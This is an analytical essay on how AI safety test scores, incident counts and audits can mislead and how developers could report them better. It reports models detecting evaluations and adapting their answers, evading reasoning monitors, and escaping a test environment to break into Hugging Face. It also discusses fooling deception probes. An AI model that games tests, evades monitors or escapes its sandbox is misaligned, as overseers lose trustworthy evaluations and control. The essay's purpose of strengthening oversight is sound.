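Even a hard, well-designed test can mislead if the model behaves differently during testing. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card (its report of test results) for GPT-6.2 Astra noted more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes. By December, OpenAI was saying that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news feed.

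Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. Then:

measured rate = 5% × share of tests it doesn't recognise

If a model misbehaves 5% of the time in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test, its score depends on how many tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of them, the developer will report a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If the next model behaves the same way but recognises 96%, the reported rate will fall fivefold to 0.2%, although users will see as much misbehaviour as before.

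Developers could publish how often a model showed signs of recognising a test, so that readers could at least discount the score accordingly. The count would miss cases where the model recognised the test without showing it, and these are more likely if models are getting better at evading monitors.

Models' ability to recognize tests is a much less serious problem for jailbreak tests than for tests of how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring. A real attacker can send the same prompts as FAR.AI, so a model that refuses them because they look like a test will also refuse the attacker.

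### One name for different tests

Scores that two developers report under the same name can also measure different things. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions too ambiguous to answer from the information given and another set with clear answers. Ren and colleagues found that general capability had a correlation of −0.37 with scores on the ambiguous questions and 0.77 with scores on the clear ones. The clear questions serve only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind had reported results on them as a safety metric. A score reported only as "BBQ: 96%" could refer to either set.

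The choice of topic to test matters just as much. *State of Jailbreaks* describes a model that the institute's testers jailbroke in about five hours for biological weapons requests and in about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A developer could truthfully publish either figure as the time its safeguards lasted.

Rankings with similar names can also seem to contradict each other. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from a company that sells security products, puts xAI's Grok 4.7 High third for security. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 the weakest of the four models it tested. xAI may have greatly improved its safeguards between the two versions, or F5 Labs may run an easier test, but the rankings alone don't show which explanation is right.

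### What tests of behaviour can't show

Better tests would help with all of these problems, but Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that some safety claims cannot be verified by any behavioural test. They accept that such tests can measure bias or show that a model has a particular ability, but not that they can show something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective throughout testing is as likely to produce a clean result as a model without one, so by the likelihood ratio used earlier, a clean result does not help distinguish between them.

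Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and concluded that many presume evidence that independent evaluators can't currently obtain. This conclusion is less convincing. They put California's SB 53 in their worst category, but that law mostly requires developers to describe their approach, and a developer can comply without proving that its model has no hidden aims. They do distinguish complying with a law from verifying the claim behind it. They checked only four of the 21 texts directly, though California's was one of them.

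One proposed way to detect deception is to examine the model's internal activity, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. In research cited for this approach, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, however, such a probe will flag about ten honest answers for every deceptive one.

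A developer could also train a model to look honest to the probe. Seth and Sankarapu therefore also want evidence of which parts of the model its refusals depend on and whether those parts emerged during safety training. An independent evaluator would reproduce the results in a sealed computing environment and publish them even if they were bad. Seth and Sankarapu think some of this is already practical for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones.

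Aviation also relies on tests and probabilities, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the ways they can. An aircraft's behavior also doesn't depend on whether it is being inspected.

AI control researchers offer a better reply. They aim to design monitoring and restrictions that hold even if the model is trying to defeat them. A developer then has to show that its model couldn't do much damage at its worst, rather than prove what the model's aims are. Outsiders can test this by attacking the defences, as METR's David Rein did at Anthropic. Seth and Sankarapu object that control addresses a different question, because it limits the risk only as long as the defences hold. That is true, but a company can promise, maintain and report on its defences, so they are a better subject for a commitment than a model's hidden aims. The weakness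 of these tests is that human attackers may be less inventive than the model they are standing in for.

### A model's score and a company's promise

Most safety commitments describe what a company will do, which a model's test score doesn't measure. Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, but that test couldn't have revealed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, because FAR.AI tests the safeguards that customers encounter and the gap was in conversations with contractors.

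A bad score doesn't prove that a developer broke a promise either. Grok 4.5's price of $58 is alarming, but it would show a breach only if xAI had promised a particular level of resistance. A good score also doesn't show that a developer followed its own procedure. The invented company that released four models might find that its untested fourth scores as well as its third, since the two are nearly the same, but it would still have broken its promise to have outsiders test every model before release.

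If a company promises to meet a specific test score, its score can show directly whether it kept the promise. xAI, for example, set a limit of 50% dishonesty on the MASK test. Until xAI removed that limit in June 2026, anyone able to run the same test on the same model could have checked whether the company met it. In other cases, a poor score is a reason to ask the company what it did.

### What has to accompany a score

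Two scores on the same test are comparable only if the reader knows five things about each.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | Developers keep changing a model before and after release |
| Safeguards on or off | With them off, the score shows what the model can do. With them on, it shows how well the company prevents misuse |
| Effort | More time, money or skill finds more faults |
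| Tester | A developer testing its own model has an interest in the result, and outsiders differ in skill and access |
| Date | Attacks improve, and testers revise their methods |

Even one round of testing can cover different versions of a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes outside organisations that examined both early snapshots and final versions of an Anthropic model. A fault in a snapshot may be gone by release, and a later change can introduce a new one.

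The number of attempts an attacker makes can affect their chance of success more than the choice of model does. In Gray Swan's chemical weapons test, Gemini 4 Neon was about four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to fail within one attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed about 95% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 51% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which is less than a twofold difference.

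The effort behind safety tests may also be falling. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. If testers find fewer faults in this year's model than in last year's, they may have had less time to look.

The best way to compare results between years is to recalculate the old figure using the new method, which also works for toxic releases. A tester that improves its attacks can also run them against last year's model and publish both results. This works only if the developer keeps the old model and its safeguards available, which a reporting rule could easily require.

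## Matching the form of the report to the commitment

Test scores rarely show whether a developer kept a promise, so outsiders depend on what the company reports about its own conduct. Publishing figures worked well for factory emissions and badly for purchased electricity, where companies could meet targets with certificates from old dams. An economic model from 1991 helps explain the difference.

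### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers so often pay a fixed wage when they could measure output and reward it. One of their examples is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the tested skills. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave students answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating.

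A simplified version of the model fits an AI developer. The developer divides its effort between measured work *t*₁, such as arranging the outside tests that a published figure counts, and unmeasured work *t*₂, such as investigating strange results that no figure covers. It values a unit of either at 1. The published figure brings an extra reward *b* for each unit of measured work, perhaps through better press or an easier time with regulators. The developer then chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

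(1 + *b*) × *t*₁ + *t*₂ − ½(*t*₁² + *t*₂²) − *γ* × *t*₁ × *t*₂

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of a task costs more than the last. The last term, with *γ* above zero, means that the two tasks compete, for example because the same few engineers do both. At the best choice, an extra unit of each task brings in exactly what it costs:

1 + *b* = *t*₁ + *γ* × *t*₂ and 1 = *t*₂ + *γ* × *t*₁

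Solving the two equations gives

*t*₁ = (1 + *b* − *γ*) ÷ (1 − *γ*²) and *t*₂ = (1 − *γ* − *γ* × *b*) ÷ (1 − *γ*²)

| Reward *b* | Measured work, *γ* = 0.5 | Unmeasured work, *γ* = 0.5 | Measured work, *γ* = 0 | Unmeasured work, *γ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The reward does harm only when the tasks compete, because it then draws effort away from work the figure doesn't measure. Total effort still rises from 1.33 to 2, so the developer would look busier even though it had stopped its unmeasured work.

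Whether that is bad depends on whether one kind of work can replace the other. Suppose safety needs both, so that its value is *t*₁ × *t*₂. With *γ* = 0.5, that value is 0.44 without any reward. A small reward (*b* = 0.25) raises it to 0.50, but a large one (*b* = 1) reduces it to zero. Unmeasured work stops once *b* reaches 1/*γ* − 1, so the more closely the two kinds of work compete, the smaller the reward needed to stop it. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 0.11 is enough.

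Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a stronger result for tasks that draw on one pool of attention. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract doesn't reward the measured one at all. They used this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing a renovation on time, since the builder might hurry and neglect details the contract can't specify.

Work on one task can also make another easier. For example, keeping good logs for a published figure makes it easier to investigate strange results. In such cases *γ* is negative, and rewarding the measured work increases the unmeasured work too.

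The simplified version leaves out the original's noisy measurements, the worker's dislike of risk, and the employer's choice of how large the reward should be. Neither the equations nor the table accounts for metric gaming. The model also covers only what the developer does, but a report that doesn't change the developer's conduct could still help readers tell a careful developer from a careless one. Nobody has measured *b* or *γ* for an AI company, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions.

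### When a fixed indicator helps

The model suggests using a fixed indicator only when pursuing it takes little effort away from unmeasured work and the stakes are moderate. Three further conditions come from the assumption that the indicator accurately counts the work.

1. **Stable definition.** A tonne of carbon dioxide means the same thing every year. AI capabilities are much harder to pin down, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that those relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.
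2. **Observable event.** A mine inspector either issues a citation or doesn't. Nobody can observe the moment at which a risk becomes "sufficiently minimized".
3. **Outside check.** Air monitors cast doubt on American factories' reports of toxic releases because the factories didn't control the monitors.
4. **Little competition with unmeasured work.** Power companies that cut emission rates at the plants they had to report on let them rise at the small plants they didn't.
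5. **Moderate stakes.** Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring a threshold crossed could have meant pausing for years, and staff felt pressure to conclude that no model had crossed it.

The last condition doesn't require a penalty. The emissions and mine safety rules punished nobody for a bad figure, and conduct improved anyway.

Here is how seven common safety commitments do on the five conditions. The ratings are judgements, and people could reasonably change some of them.

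| Commitment | Stable definition | Observable event | Outside check | Little competition | Moderate stakes | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish documents on time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Date |
| Give outside testers time and access | Mostly | Yes | Yes, by the testers | Mostly | Yes | Figures for each model |
| Resolve outside testers' findings | Partly | Yes | Yes, by the testers | Partly | Mostly | Count, with a list |
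| Report incidents | Partly | Only if someone detects them | Partly | Partly | Only without a penalty for high counts | Count, with a measure of detection |
| Reach a security level | No | No | Yes, in private | No | No | A few facts and an auditor's opinion |
| Judge whether a model has crossed a threshold | No | No | Yes, in private | Partly | Depends on the response | Answers to fixed questions |
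| Keep the overall risk acceptable | No | No | Partly | No | No | Written argument and an auditor's opinion |

A fixed metric works well for publication dates because anyone can compare the date of a release with the date of its safety report. But a developer can publish an empty document on time, so the date is useful only alongside a rule about content.

Reporting testers' days needs more care, because an accurate count can omit the limits placed on their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating, a total of 18 person-days. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), they were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let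 OpenAI redact any non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of a single week.

To test what auditors need, Goyal and colleagues also trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how much of a model's internals each could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating whether the model treated two groups differently. But access was decisive for catching a developer that had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In tests on four large language models, seeing one layer of internal activity was crucial for detecting lies, but deeper access didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

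The first two experiments used small, artificial models, so the exact trade-offs won't carry over to frontier AI. Still, a useful entry on outside testing has to include the access, computing power and number of days the testers had.

Findings should stay open until the tester who reported them agrees that they are fixed. Otherwise the developer can lower its count of open findings by closing them itself. The age and seriousness of open findings are more informative than the total number of findings, which readers should ignore because a developer could lower it by hiring more lenient testers.

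Security is the clearest real example of competition between tasks, if Karnofsky was right to worry that Anthropic's conspicuous security measures came at the expense of routine work. Publishing a security level would add to the pressure to favor conspicuous measures, and an absence of known thefts is weak evidence of good security. A developer could instead publish the date of its last penetration test by outsiders and give the details to an auditor.

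Much of the confidential evidence that METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, so reporting only that a threshold was "not crossed" would hide the uncertainty in that judgement. Readers also need to know who made the judgement, what evidence counted against it, and what would change it.

### Why a careful developer may report more incidents

A developer can report only the incidents it knows about:

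reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected

Suppose a developer spends a year improving both its safeguards and its monitoring:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 50 | 30 |
| Share detected | 20% | 80% |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 24 |

Actual incidents fall by 40%, but reported incidents more than double, so a reader who saw only the reported figure would think the year had gone badly.

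*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's models evaded internal monitoring on their way to Hugging Face. Until OpenAI noticed, even an honest count by the company would have been too low.

To correct for this, a developer can plant fake violations and count how many its monitors catch. If they catch 40 out of 50, they detect about 80% of violations, so 24 reported incidents suggest about 30 real ones. The estimate of 30 is too low if real violations are harder to spot than planted ones, which is likely when a model is trying to avoid the monitors.

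The developer should also publish its false alarms, because a monitor that flags every session would catch all 50 planted violations and still be useless. For this reason, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, asks auditors to report their detection and false-alarm rates together.

An incident count also depends on the definition of an incident. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger California's reporting duty, so a count based on that law's definition would have missed one of the year's most serious known incidents. A regulator that fines developers for each reported incident would, in the model's terms, attach a negative reward to detection.

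### One report written three ways

Cedar is the invented company with four models described earlier. Outsiders tested the first model for 15 working days, the second for three, and an outdated version of the third for three. Engineers fixed a dangerous fault in the third model, but nobody retested it afterwards. The fourth model was not tested. Cedar's monitoring improved as shown in the table above.

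With metrics only, its annual report might look like this:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Models released | 3 | 4 |
| Share tested by outsiders before release | 67% | 75% |
| Outside testers' working days | 12 | 21 |
| Longest delay between a release and its safety report | 14 days | 6 days |
| Outside findings still open on 31 December | 2 | 0 |
| Confirmed safety incidents | 10 | 24 |
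| Models past the biological weapons threshold | 0 | 0 |

Cedar did some of its best work on incidents, yet the incident count is the only figure that gets worse. The count of open findings is zero, even though one fault may still be there.

With narrative only, Cedar could write:

> We released four models this year. Leading independent experts examined our most important models before launch. They found one could be led to give dangerous biological instructions, and our engineers fixed the fault within a week. Our monitoring is much stronger than last year, and we investigated every incident it found. We thought hard about whether our most capable model had reached our biological weapons threshold. It answers most textbook questions, but novices who used it in a laboratory trial did little better than those who used a search engine. We concluded it remains below the threshold, and we are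 confident the overall risk is low.

This is better than most boilerplate. It describes a specific fault and explains the threshold judgement, which the metrics showed only as a zero. But it omits the fact that the fourth model was not tested.

A combined report starts with an entry for every model:

| Model | Outside working days | Tested version was the released one | Testers could switch safeguards off | Findings | Fixed and retested | Fixed but not retested |
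|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | No | No | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | | | | | |

It continues with answers to fixed questions:

> We confirmed 24 incidents (10 last year). Our monitors caught 40 of 50 planted violations (10 of 50 last year) and wrongly flagged 3 in 1,000 harmless sessions (2 in 1,000 last year).
>
> **Why did no outsider test Model 4?** We treated it as a minor update. We did not check whether the extra training had weakened its safeguards.
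>
> **What is the strongest evidence against your threshold judgement?** In our trial, 4 of 20 novices who used Model 1 completed the task, compared with 2 of 20 who used a search engine. Two of our five reviewers thought the model had reached the threshold. We will publish a larger trial by 30 June.
>
> **What does your overall risk rating depend on?** We rate the risk as low, mainly because of our monitors, which missed 10 of the 50 planted violations.

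In the narrative, novices with the model "did little better" than the others. Here the reader can see that twice as many succeeded, though the trial was so small that chance could explain the difference.

Cedar is a fairly honest company. A negligent one would have different opportunities in each format:

| What a negligent developer might do | Metrics only | Narrative only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
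| Release a model without an outside test | Lowers the share, but doesn't identify the model | Easy to hide behind "our most important models" | Visible |
| Give testers an old version | Hidden | Hidden | It has to admit this or lie |
| Fix a fault and never retest it | Hidden | Hidden | It has to admit this or lie |
| Monitor badly and find few incidents | Hidden, and improves the count | Hidden | Visible, unless it plants easy violations |
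| Overrule reviewers who think a model has crossed a threshold | Hidden | Hidden | It has to admit this or lie |
| Leave out a model it uses only internally | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Lying is riskier than leaving something out, but even a reader of the combined report cannot tell whether there was a fifth model. Someone has to look inside the company to find out.

### What auditors can add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to developers' confidential information. The auditors would verify what a company says about safety and security, and judge its practices against outside standards. The second task goes beyond the audits Illinois will require.

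They describe four levels of assurance. The cost estimates are their own and very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Usually weeks, with several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
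| 2. Moderate | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Selective use of favourable results, or a tested model that differs from the released one | Undisclosed models, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Major undisclosed training runs, most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
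| 4. Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Level 1 auditors would probably take Cedar's list of models at face value. At level 2, auditors could discover that the third model wasn't the version outsiders had tested, and could interview the two reviewers who disagreed about the threshold. Finding a fifth model that Cedar had deliberately hidden might take a level 3 audit, in which auditors track how the company uses its computing power. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

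An auditor of a fixed metric mainly checks that the count is complete and follows the definition, while an auditor of a narrative can read the supporting evidence, repeat some of the tests, and say whether the conclusion follows. Auditors can also find faults that neither format covers. At Anthropic, METR found that changing one software setting caused the company to misclassify the activity of internal AI agents, making it much less likely that anyone would monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

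Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can also mislead readers about a company if the auditors correctly assess one system while the company runs a riskier one elsewhere. Findings go out of date within days or weeks if the developer changes a filter or gives a model new tools. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit report to state its scope, level of assurance and assumptions, and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

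### Cost, independence and secrecy

Cost is the weakest objection, since a $1 million audit is a small expense for a developer with annual revenue above $500 million. The shortage of skilled people is a stronger one. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations can do this work, so those that can might have to move staff away from research and pre-release model testing. The burden is also unfair if only careful developers volunteer for it.

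Independence is a more serious problem. Financial auditors missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors' dependence on a few large clients. Rules elsewhere often treat 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as too much from one client, and a specialist AI auditor could easily exceed that because there are so few frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues want the sector to move away from companies paying their auditors directly, and they propose an official body to inspect the auditors' work. Some of the group work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the outcome.

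Other possible auditors also face doubts. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with catastrophic AI risk. Using a government body wouldn't settle these doubts either. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently had officials at the US government's AI testing centre report informally to one of its offices, although the centre is supposed to be independent.

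The dispute over secrecy is mostly about who decides what the public can read, which is hard to settle because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication.

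Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

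Charnock and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise on publication. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months, including any recommendations the developer hadn't yet addressed. The developer could redact sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The public would then see the number of recommendations still open, which is hard to game, and the reasoning behind it.

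Legal risk would remain. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on what had gone wrong. An AI developer that invites auditors could likewise create evidence for a future lawsuit, while one that refuses is protected by not knowing what they would have found. As long as audits are voluntary, this gives even a careful developer a reason to limit what auditors can see.
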